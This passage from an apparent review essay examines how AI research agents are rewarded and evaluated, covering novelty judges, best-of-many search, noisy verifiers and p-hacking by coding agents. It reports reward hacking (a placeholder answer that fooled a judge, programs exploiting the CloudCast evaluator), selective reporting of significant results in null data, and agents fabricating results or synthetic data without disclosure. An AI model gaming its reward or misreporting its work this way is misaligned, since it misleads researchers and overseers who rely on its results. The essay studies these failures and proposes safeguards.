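The new search treats repeated tests as wasteful, which can make its findings less reliable. It would probably have dropped the gout drug's crucial second assay as a near-duplicate of the first. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting with stronger or conflicting evidence. A laboratory that used it would need a separate budget for replication.

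### Novelty scored by AI judges

Many research ideas come without a dataset to test them on, so developers often have an AI judge score the idea itself. *Debate as Reward* treats novelty as too hard for a language model to judge reliably. In its experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model was given the research question behind a published paper and rewarded if a judge found that its proposed method matched the paper's. Only the judge could see the paper's abstract.

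The model found several ways to earn the reward without a good idea. It wrote too much, added specific but irrelevant details, or was so vague that almost anything would match. In the strangest exploit, it wrote a placeholder instead of an answer. The judge, which had the abstract, filled in the missing idea itself, compared that idea with the abstract and awarded full marks. Average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and settled near 1. The developers discovered the cause only when they read the high-scoring answers.

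The developers tried more than fifty prompts for the judge and settled on a panel of three copies of a model, two to debate each idea and one to decide. They tested it on 177 cases labeled by seven experts. All the ideas the panel accepted were good, compared with 85% of those a single judge accepted. But the panel accepted only 30% of the good ideas. Given its overall accuracy of 78%, this implies that it accepted about 17 ideas. Even if one in ten of the ideas it accepts were bad, it would have a 17% chance of making no mistakes in 17 acceptances. The developers also used the same 177 cases to choose among their prompts and designs, so the perfect score is probably optimistic.

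Experts rated the model's ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible after training, but nobody carried out any of the ideas. Novelty rose from 2.83 to 3.43 on a five-point scale, and feasibility fell from 3.29 to 3.13. For this comparison, the trained model chose the most novel of its ten attempts at each question. An AI judge that compared ideas head to head found a much larger drop in feasibility, even without this selection.

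Feasibility can also suffer when novelty plays no part in the reward. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans for goals taken from published papers, and left judgments of novelty to people. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan, and the reward was the share of rubric items the plan satisfied. The frozen copy's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. The stronger model graded the plans as increasingly inefficient in cost and effort, while the frozen copy gave them higher marks for efficiency.

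Goel and colleagues asked machine-learning experts to compare the model's plans at step 100 of training with the original model's. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time overall, but preferred them on feasibility only 36% of the time. Later in training, the plans gained unnecessary details that may have fooled the grader. A checklist that rewards thoroughness can also make plans less feasible, so a drop in feasibility is weak evidence against novelty rewards in particular.

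One response is to include feasibility in the reward. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained models to write long-term research proposals from the titles of US government grants. An agent could search the literature, simulate a debate or challenge an assumption, and it chose how adventurous to be at each step. GPT-4.1 scored the finished proposal for its distance from earlier work, its feasibility and its relevance, and the reward was the average of the three scores. The feasibility score depended only on the weakest part of the plan, so an agent could not offset one impossible experiment with several easy ones.

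The average still lets novelty compensate for poor feasibility. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, a wild proposal might get 0.9 for novelty and 0.3 for feasibility, while a more careful one might get 0.5 and 0.7. If both get 0.9 for relevance, both average 0.70. Multiplying the scores instead would favor the careful proposal, 0.32 to 0.24.

Kargupta and colleagues report that training widened the range of research directions by 28%, raised originality by up to 66 percentage points, and raised predicted impact by up to 32 points. But the proposals describe years of future work, so these gains don't show whether the central ideas are true. Even a feasible proposal may rest on a false idea, because a laboratory can easily test a false hypothesis.

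### A test where every claim has a known answer

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, directly measured whether AI-generated claims were true. They used two public tables of machine-learning results. One records the accuracy of every neural network in a large family of small designs, and the other covers 30,000 combinations of training settings. An AI generator proposed claims about how two choices interact, for example that changing one connection in a network helps less when another connection is missing. The tables show whether any such claim is true. For the first table, 198 of the 1,740 possible claims are true, and for the second, 41 of 296.

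A panel of other language models rated the probability of every claim without seeing the tables. Yang and Shi then adjusted the ratings to match how often such claims were true, which gave each claim a baseline probability. They preregistered their main predictions and criteria before each stage of the study.

In one stage, Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly rewrote the generator's instructions and procedure, keeping the version whose claims an AI judge rated highest for novelty and quality. Yang and Shi then tested this version with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on both tables. The judge's scores rose in every case, but the share of true claims fell by 46–68%. For Sonnet on the first table, it fell from 79% to 43%.

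The instructions had come to forbid the two kinds of claim that were most often true, on the grounds that experts would find them obvious. This explains part of the damage, but on the second table the remaining claims were also true less often than the generators' ordinary claims of the same kind (35–43%, compared with 80–96%). Earlier runs had already suggested why the reward might be risky. The judge tended to give higher novelty ratings to sets of claims that the panel considered less likely (a correlation of −0.58), so rewarding novelty partly meant rewarding improbability.

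Yang and Shi mainly scored claims by what they call excess truth. A true claim earns 1 minus its baseline probability, and a false one loses its baseline probability. This is a clear improvement on the surprise bonus, because a generator whose claims are true only as often as the panel's baseline probabilities imply scores zero on average, however unlikely the claims are.

But excess truth can still reward long-shot claims. If a generator gives a claim a probability *p* and the baseline is *b*, the expected score is

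*p*(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b* = *p* − *b*.

The generator gains by asserting any claim to which it assigns a higher probability than the panel does. If the panel assigns 5% and the generator assigns 10%, the claim has a positive expected score by the generator's estimate, but a 90% chance of being false. A proper scoring rule would also reward the generator for having better information than the panel, but the generator would have to report its 10% estimate.

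The results showed this weakness. With Sonnet on the first table, the instructions tuned for the judge raised excess truth by 0.88 per run of ten claims, even though most of those claims were false. Yang and Shi had anticipated this and counted a gain in excess truth as an improvement only if the share of true claims was at least 80% of the comparison group's.

Their best method met that condition. The generator drafts 30 claims, and a second call keeps the 10 that best fit a rule: the generator must consider the claim at least 55% likely but expect other models to put it below 50%. With Sonnet on the first table, this method raised excess truth by 1.77 per run compared with asking for ten claims directly, and the share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%. When the second call instead kept the claims most likely to be true, excess truth did not improve.

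The gain is promising but fragile. Sonnet often proposed the same claims in different runs, and removing the ten that contributed most eliminated almost all of the gain over the direct runs. When Yang and Shi allowed for this repetition, the 90% interval widened from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. They tested the full method with only one model on one table. How the method works is also unclear, because when they asked Sonnet separately for its beliefs, it rated only 27% of the selected claims at 55% or higher, compared with 45% of the rejected ones.

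More evidence did not always make the claims more accurate. In another stage, GPT-6 Astra could choose 100 small experiments and read the results before proposing anything. Real results led to better claims than shuffled ones on both tables, so the model was using the information. Its share of true claims rose from 90% to 95% on the second table but fell from 69% to 50% on the first, because there it moved to claims that the panel considered much less likely. Those claims still did better than the panel expected.

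The stage with the AI judge comes close to directly testing whether a novelty reward causes false claims. However, Yang and Shi ran the optimizer with that reward only once, and another run might have produced less harmful instructions. They also changed the generator's instructions rather than training it, and rewarded novelty together with quality. Neither their study nor those of AutoDiscovery, Debate as Reward, the rubric rewards and Night Science randomly assigned a novelty reward to otherwise identical agents and counted the false claims.

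That experiment would take fairly little compute with tables of known results, because every claim could be checked by looking it up. Each optimization in Yang and Shi's study tried nine candidate versions in six runs each, or 54 runs. Twenty optimizations with novelty in the reward and twenty without would take 2,160 runs, plus a final test of each winner.

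## Experiments that reward only the best result

Some research agents pursue long-shot bets even though they aren't rewarded for surprise or novelty, because their developers count only the best of many attempts. Suppose a model can write a program in a safe style that scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, or in a risky style that scores 40, with a standard deviation of 15. The safe style is better for a single attempt. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is about 63 for the safe style and 78 for the risky one.

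Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, point out that standard training is a poor match for developers who use only the best of many responses, because it optimizes the average score, while the best response depends on the upper tail of the scores. Winner-take-all contests also encourage risk, but here the risk can benefit the developer, who loses only computing time when an attempt fails.

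### From the average to the maximum

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a system built around this idea. It continues training an open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on a single problem. The model makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and all 25,600 attempts together cost about $500. The average attempt can be terrible, because the only goal is to find one solution better than any known before.

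Ordinary reinforcement learning suits this goal poorly. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, cutting that to 1,900 might require a breakthrough, but the reward for the two programs would be nearly the same. TTT-Discover therefore uses an "entropic" objective. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, write it as

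(1/β) ln E[e^(βR)],

where *R* is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and β controls the appetite for risk. (TTT-Discover leaves out the factor 1/β, which makes no difference to the best strategy when β is fixed.) As β approaches zero, this becomes the average reward. As β grows, it approaches the maximum.

For example, a safe approach might always earn 0.5, while a risky one earns 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing.

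| β | Value of the safe approach | Value of the risky approach |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The risky approach becomes more attractive once β passes about 4.4. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar switch in a toy problem with 100 options. They started the model near an option worth 0.6, while the best option was worth 1. Training settled on the 0.6 option when β was below 4 and found the best one when β was 4 or more. They also proved that beyond some point, raising β further slows learning.

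Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that no fixed β worked well across tasks. In training, each attempt gets a weight proportional to e^(βR), where R is its reward. Early on, when rewards vary widely, a large β gives almost all the weight to a few lucky attempts, which makes training unstable. Later, rewards may differ by only 0.01, and a β of 5 then gives the better attempt only 5% more weight than the worse one.

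TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each group of 64 attempts so that the weights' Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal weights is always ln 2. Splitting the weight evenly among half the attempts and giving the rest none would produce the same divergence. Because β adapts to the spread of the rewards, a small late improvement can influence training as much as a large early one.

The model also builds on its earlier solutions instead of always starting from scratch. The system chooses a starting point using a score much like the one in AutoDiscovery's tree search, but the score uses the best result that came from each starting point instead of the average.

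### Results with exact and noisy scores

In the mathematics problems, the model writes code that constructs an object, such as a step function, and a checker calculates the bound that the object proves. Erdős' minimum overlap problem, for example, concerns splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of equal size so that no difference between their members occurs too often. The table compares TTT-Discover with the previous record and with 25,600 attempts by the same model without further training.

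| Problem | Better is | Previous record | Untrained attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover set two records and missed the third. It tied the records on two circle-packing problems using a smaller model. The untrained attempts also beat the old Erdős record, set by Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve. When the check is exact, the best of 25,600 attempts is a real discovery even if luck produced it.

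Scores in the other tasks are noisy or only approximate the real goal. Running times vary, contest scores depend on the test cases, and a score for cleaning up gene-activity data may not reflect how biologically accurate the cleaned data is.

| Task | Better is | Previous best | Untrained attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriMul GPU program, A100 chip (microseconds) | Lower | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
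| TriMul GPU program, H100 chip (microseconds) | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest, geometry | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest, scheduling | Higher | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Cleaning gene-activity data, blood cells | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The GPU gains are much too large to be timing noise. In the geometry contest, the system scored only 65 points, or about 0.01%, more than the best human. That would have won the contest, but it is weak evidence of a better algorithm. On another GPU task, MLA-Decode, the system's programs were slightly slower on average than the best human's on all three machines. On the gene data, retraining the model added little, since OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve that doesn't retrain the model, scored 0.70. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that a better score on that benchmark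 doesn't guarantee biological validity.

They also tested parts of the method separately on the H100 task. The full system's best program ran in 1,203 microseconds on their own timer. Training for the average reward instead gave 1,986, and a constant β of 2 gave 1,484. Without reusing earlier solutions, the best program took 5,274, hardly faster than the untrained attempts. Reuse therefore mattered even more than rewarding risk, although each figure is the time of the best program from a run, and another run might differ.

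Rewarding the best result is also different from rewarding novelty. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) added rules that rejected new solutions too similar to existing ones. The rules made the searches more varied on most of the five tasks but rarely improved their best scores. Using part of the budget for independent attempts and then refining the best of them worked more reliably.

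### The luckiest attempt

Noisy scores can make a useless change look like an improvement even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect. It scores each version on a separate sample of 400 questions, so each score has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The best of the 100 will score about 85%, or 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy. A single version would do that well by chance only about 0.6% of the time, so an agent that reported the winner without mentioning the other 99 would seem to have strong evidence. The winner's expected score on new questions is still 80%.

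If some changes really help, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for this. When the true effects have standard deviation *s* and the independent measurement errors have standard deviation *e*, the real share of the winner's lead over the average change is, on average,

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

If the true effects of 100 changes vary by 1 point and the measurement errors by 2 points, the change with the highest score appears 5.6 points better than the average change, but only 1.1 points of that are real.

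Hu and Tang measured how much picking the best result inflates scores in small Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the system tried four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13–20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions, and with 256 it was 1–5 points higher. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably produce better instructions. A developer can therefore keep choosing the top scorer, but should test it on unused questions before reporting its accuracy.

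Yuksekgonul and colleagues took similar precautions. They timed each of the 20 most promising H100 programs three more times and submitted the one with the best average to the official leaderboard. For the contests, they submitted their three best programs to be run on hidden test cases. They trained the gene-data program on pancreas cells and reported its scores on blood and lung cells.

Noise can also mislead the search, as in the noisy-TV problem. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the entropic objective overvalues an approach by βσ²/2. At a β of 5, an approach whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 looks 0.1 better than an equally good one with no errors. An agent trained this way has a reason to prefer experiments with unreliable results.

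Using separate data to guide a search and to pick its final result can help. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe agents that compete in machine-learning contests. In earlier work, choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9–13 percentage points, though part of that gain is luck because the test score is noisy too. AIRA2 hides the answers from its agents, guides the search with one fixed sample, and picks the final entry with another. Its performance kept improving in longer searches, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that noisy evaluation had caused the decline that others had blamed on memorised data.

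Telling an agent to be careful may work less well. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), strict validation guidelines in the prompt slightly improved the entries that agents chose but lowered the quality of the best entry available.

### When the verifier has a gap

Measuring a solution again reveals a lucky score but not an exploited flaw in the verifier, because the exploit works every time. Sakarvadia and colleagues found this problem in CloudCast, a task in which a model designs an algorithm for moving data cheaply between cloud providers. The score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars), and the researchers judged each search by its highest score.

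Genuine CloudCast solutions scored at most about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of $99. Some programs scored above 0.015, which implies a cost below $66. Sakarvadia and colleagues read the code and found that some programs written by the model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, tried to use the evaluator to test candidate answers and pick the highest scorer, instead of using an algorithm designed from the information provided. They then discarded every CloudCast solution that scored above 0.015.

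Searching for the highest score makes even a rare exploit dangerous. An exploit that a model finds once in 10,000 attempts barely affects the average score, but it has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 25,600 attempts. If it outscores every legitimate solution, it is selected as the best result. An entropic objective would also train the model to produce more exploits like it.

The filter was reasonable for comparing search methods on a familiar task, but it would be a poor safeguard for research. It misses any exploit that scores below 0.015 and would discard a real breakthrough that scored higher. For an open problem, nobody knows the highest achievable score in advance. An implausibly high score is a good reason to read the code, but it isn't enough to tell whether the agent cheated.

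### When the verifier is exact

Many open mathematical problems offer better protection. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public platform where agents from different developers work on such problems. Anyone can download the verifiers and the best solutions, and the agents discuss their progress in a forum. By May 2026, the agents had set 11 records. Two of these narrowly beat TTT-Discover's results, including a bound of 0.380871 for the Erdős problem. TTT-Discover's earlier bound of 0.380876 is still true.

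Their best-known result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 593 spheres. The platform's agents found one with 594, and Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend it to 604. At one stage, the agents' arrangement of 594 spheres was invalid because some spheres overlapped, though by so little that ordinary computer arithmetic could have missed it. One agent noticed that certain products of the coordinates were almost whole numbers and made them exactly whole, which produced a valid arrangement. A later paper, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026), reports new lower bounds in 19 dimensions.

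In these experiments, a failed attempt uses computing time but misleads nobody. The same is true of a proof that a proof checker rejects. But people still have to build the verifier correctly. Bianchi and colleagues had to strengthen theirs repeatedly against invalid solutions and numerical errors, and they raised the precision of the kissing-number check to 80 digits. Even an exact verifier doesn't make agents choose the right problems. Bianchi and colleagues warn that a public leaderboard may draw agents toward quick gains and away from slower, more promising work.

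How much risk a developer can safely encourage therefore depends on how often the verifier passes false results. If an agent makes 25,600 independent attempts and none is a real success, the verifier must pass fewer than about one false result in 500,000 to keep the chance of any false success below 5%. A correct proof checker can meet that standard. The gout-drug assay, with its 5% false-positive rate, would pass about 1,280 useless drugs. A second independent assay would cut that to about 64, a third to about 3, and a fourth would probably eliminate the rest. A laboratory could still search this widely if it budgeted for the repeats and treated early hits as leads. But if the drugs produced false positives by interfering with the assay itself, for example with its dye, the laboratory would need a different kind of test.

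## Experiments on how agents analyse data

When a research agent analyses data, its verifier is often a significance test. At the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05, the test should pass only 5% of false claims. Specification search, which means trying many analyses and reporting the ones that pass, can push that rate far higher without exploiting any flaw in the test. To measure how much agents do this, several teams have changed the instructions or the data and recorded what the agents reported.

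### Significant findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (*Inference After Coding Agents*, 2026) simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment program. Each had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and distress, measured at 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any outcome. They asked the agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and encouraged it to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

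Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%. These rates were high because the models chose among analyses after seeing the results, not because the individual analyses were flawed. When the researchers ran programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for this kind of trial on new data with no effects, 4–6% of the results were significant, about the rate expected by chance.

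A significant finding from GPT-6-Luna was therefore almost no evidence of a real effect. The model reported one on 97 of 99 usable datasets with no effects, and on all 99 when the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. In Pauker's arithmetic, such a finding multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only about 1.02, compared with 16 for the gout-drug assay. Even for Opus 5.5, the multiplier could not exceed 1.85 (1/0.54), which would raise the probability that the gout-drug claim is true from 2% to less than 4%.

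Agents might make mistakes unusually easily on simulated data, so Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published economics studies. They shuffled the treatment labels in two and added an imaginary treatment to the third, so that the treatment had no real effect in any of them. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 97% of 102 datasets made this way.

### What the agent would have found in Card and Krueger's data

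In 1994, David Card and Alan Krueger published a famous study comparing fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with those in neighboring Pennsylvania, which had not. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the original data on 410 restaurants. They told it to compare the change in employment in the two states and report the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. It concluded that the higher minimum wage had added about three full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant (*p* = 0.025), close to Card and Krueger's own result.

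The researchers then ran the agent from scratch 3,000 times, each time on 150 of the restaurants, chosen at random. The choices that most affected significance were how to measure employment (four main options) and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. For each run, the researchers also calculated the result using the options the agent hadn't chosen. The agent chose each option 2 to 12.6 times as often when that option gave the most significant result as when it didn't, and its *p*-values clustered just below 0.05.

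The agent considered more than significance. It picked a measure that leaves out managers 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a smaller *p*-value. An AI reviewer also judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. This makes the problem hard to catch, because a referee reading any one of these reports would find a reasonable analysis.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such selection on the same task. In its run on the full data, it declined to lead with the most compelling result, saying that picking the smallest *p*-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence. It recognized the famous dataset in 19% of its runs, but disguising the data made little difference. However, the same model reported significant findings on 74% of the simulated datasets with no effects. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that is careful in one analysis will be equally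 careful in the next.

### Correcting for the agent's choices

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can repeat the whole analysis with no memory of the first attempt. The correction proposed by Gunsilius and colleagues depends on this. It runs the code from the agent's reported analysis on many smaller random samples of the data, then sorts the samples into two groups by whether the *p*-value is at least as small as the reported one. Fresh copies of the agent analyse samples from both groups under the original instructions, and the researchers count how often the copies choose the reported analysis in each group. If the results had no influence on the agent's choice, the two rates should be about equal and the reported *p*-value needs no correction.

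On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna returned to its original analysis in 12.6% of the samples where that analysis looked at least as significant as it had on the real data, and in 7.2% of the others. If the minimum wage had no effect, the original analysis would give a *p*-value of 0.0252 or less in 252 of 10,000 datasets, and the agent would report it in about 32 of those. It would also report the same analysis in about 701 of the other 9,748. So of the 733 datasets where the agent reported this analysis, 32, or 4.3%, would give a result at least as significant as the real one, which makes the corrected *p*-value 0.043. Allowing for the limited number of repeat runs, it could be as high as 0.052, so the finding no longer clearly passes the 0.05 threshold.

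On the simulated datasets with no effects, correcting each analysis with 640 repeat runs reduced the false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. But the correction misses some real effects. When the program raised employment by 6.2 points, the corrected test (with 240 repeat runs) detected the effect 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. With an effect of 9.6 points, the detection rates were 88% and 99%.

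The method assumes that the agent chooses among analyses on a small sample much as it does on the full data, that it describes its own analysis accurately, and that nobody rewrites the instructions after seeing results. It also needs enough repeat runs to choose the original analysis. For 19 of the 99 datasets with no effects, none did, so the method could not produce an estimate. This would happen more often with an agent told only to find something interesting.

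Agents sometimes tried to correct their own *p*-values for the number of tests they ran, but did so erratically. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses of the minimum-wage data and raised its *p*-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gave 0.053. In its repeat runs, the count ranged from 6 to 194. On the datasets with no effects, none of the four agents gave a corrected *p*-value as its headline number.

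### Similar estimates, opposite conclusions

An agent can also change its conclusions without changing its estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested this with survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed. The question was whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The human teams' estimates had ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

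Two coding agents, Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5), each analysed the data 20 times under neutral instructions. In another 20 runs, they worked under instructions to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

| Agent and instructions | Estimates significantly in favor of the hypothesis | Runs concluding that the data support it |
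|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to seek support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to seek support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed by no more than chance could explain, but its conclusions almost completely reversed. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six outcomes had to be significantly negative. When it was told to seek support, 8 plans did, and the number of conclusions that quoted such a rule fell from 10 to 2. Only three runs openly loosened a standard.

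Missing rules can't fully explain the 16 additional verdicts of support, though, because only three fewer plans had a rule. Under neutral instructions, none of the runs with a rule concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. When Claude Code was told to seek support, at least six of the eight runs with a rule did. Under those instructions, it was also less likely to choose the demanding kind of rule that counts several outcomes (2 runs, down from 6). It seems to have read similar numbers more generously whether or not it had written down a rule.

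Codex barely responded. Its increase from three verdicts to five could easily be chance, and the number of its plans that contained a decision rule rose from none to three. Codex did show small signs of accommodation. In five runs, up from one, it accepted support from either of two measures of immigration, which gives the hypothesis two chances to pass. The share of its estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis also fell from 16% to 5%.

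Stating an opinion in the instructions affected both agents less than a request had affected Claude Code. In a third set of runs, the instructions described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimates hardly changed, and the number of verdicts of support rose only from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this resistance is recent. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents given an anti-immigration persona reported significant negative effects. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. Newer models seem better at ignoring a user's politics, but many still respond when the user wants a striking result.

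### When the correct answer is that there is no answer

A similar nudge looked harmless in a companion study. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave earlier versions of the same two agents 221 tasks in which they had to reproduce published results from the original data and code. The nudge was an instruction to select results that matched the published paper. With it, Claude Code's accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.1%. Codex's rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, largely because it stopped giving up when the code failed to run.

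Accuracy was a poor measure of harm because the published number was the correct answer on nearly all the tasks, so an agent that skewed its analysis toward that number would have scored well. In ten tasks, however, the data or code needed for the result was missing, and the correct response was to say so. Both agents always did this under the ordinary instructions. With the nudge, Claude Code did so 70% of the time and Codex 60%. In the remaining cases, they made up a result using numbers from the paper.

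The nudged agents also had a copy of the paper, which they lacked in the ordinary runs. When the researchers supplied the paper without the nudge, Claude Code's accuracy on these ten tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%. Having the published numbers was apparently enough to cause Claude Code's failures, while Codex did worse when the nudge was added. These comparisons are rough because they cover only ten tasks, with three runs of each.

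*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) consists entirely of cases like these. In each of its 33 scenarios, an agent can finish the task only through misconduct, so the correct response is to admit failure. Seven models attempted every scenario, and 34.2% of the 231 runs had an integrity problem. When data were missing, all seven models generated synthetic data and differed only in whether they disclosed it.

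When the instructions no longer pressured the models to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated synthetic data just as often. This is still a large improvement, because readers who know that data are synthetic can disregard the result. The scenarios are traps, so the 34.2% figure doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary research, where most tasks can be completed honestly.

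### Testing complete systems for four faults

Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist for four faults, without asking either system to find anything in particular. They invented a classification task so that neither system could have seen it in training. In the task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of colored shapes.

The first was choosing easy benchmarks. Each system had to pick 4 of 20 datasets. The AI Scientist chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when the list showed the best previous scores, compared with 18% when the list left them out. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, whatever they were.

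To check for training on the test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that had not trained on them could score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no such training, but The AI Scientist reported scores of 97–100% in four of its 20 runs after replacing the supplied data with a subset or with data it made up. Its papers did not always disclose this.

They also offered two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors that lowered one more than the other. Neither system consistently reported the measure that made its results look better. The order of the instructions strongly influenced Agent Laboratory. When one particular measure came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs.

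The experiment with inverted scores showed that both systems had the fourth fault, selecting results by their test scores. Of the four faults, this was the only one where the researchers found clear favoritism toward good-looking test results, and also the one where the design directly rewarded them.

### Do preregistration and logs help?

Preregistration, which means committing to an analysis before seeing the results, gives limited protection when an agent writes the plan for itself. Every run in the immigration study began with a plan, but when Claude Code was told to seek support, 12 of its 20 plans omitted a rule for the verdict. Human scientists have a stricter system, Registered Reports, in which a journal accepts a study before the results exist. A developer could come close to this by requiring a decision rule in the plan and having separate software apply it to the estimates, so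 that the agent doesn't interpret its own results.

Preregistration also depends on nobody having already run the analysis, which is difficult to guarantee when the data exist and an agent can analyse them in minutes. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a solution for studies that use a language model to label data. The researcher settles the prompts and settings on current models, registers them with a list of eligible model families, and runs the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterward. The researcher can't tune the prompts to that model before registering them because it doesn't exist yet. Over the period they studied, the average wait for a new model would have been about two weeks.

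They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and the other was how often people ate less on the second of two ordinary days (half the time). They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce it on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets. In their own preregistered test, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

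Chance may explain much of this. In the diet task, a false effect meant an answer of at least 53% on 100 pairs of days. A model whose labels were no better than coin tosses would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so a lucky result would disappear on the next model about 69% of the time, close to the 73% observed. A safeguard should remove lucky results, among other things, but the test is weaker evidence about prompts someone has worked hard to tune. Thomas and colleagues did find that at least 60% of false effects disappeared when a researcher picked the combination strategically from the 11.

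The method would not help much with an agent that has already searched a dataset and written code for the analysis it preferred, because the code would give the same answer whichever model ran it. For such an agent, the equivalent of an unreleased model is new data, or data that the developer has kept hidden.

Logs and code can reveal a search that the final paper leaves out. Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help an AI auditor detect each fault.

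| Fault | Found from the paper alone | Found with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results by test score | 32% | 67% | 27% |

The improvement is large, but the auditor still makes too many errors to judge papers alone. On average it caught 78% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the projects flagged for it would have it. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

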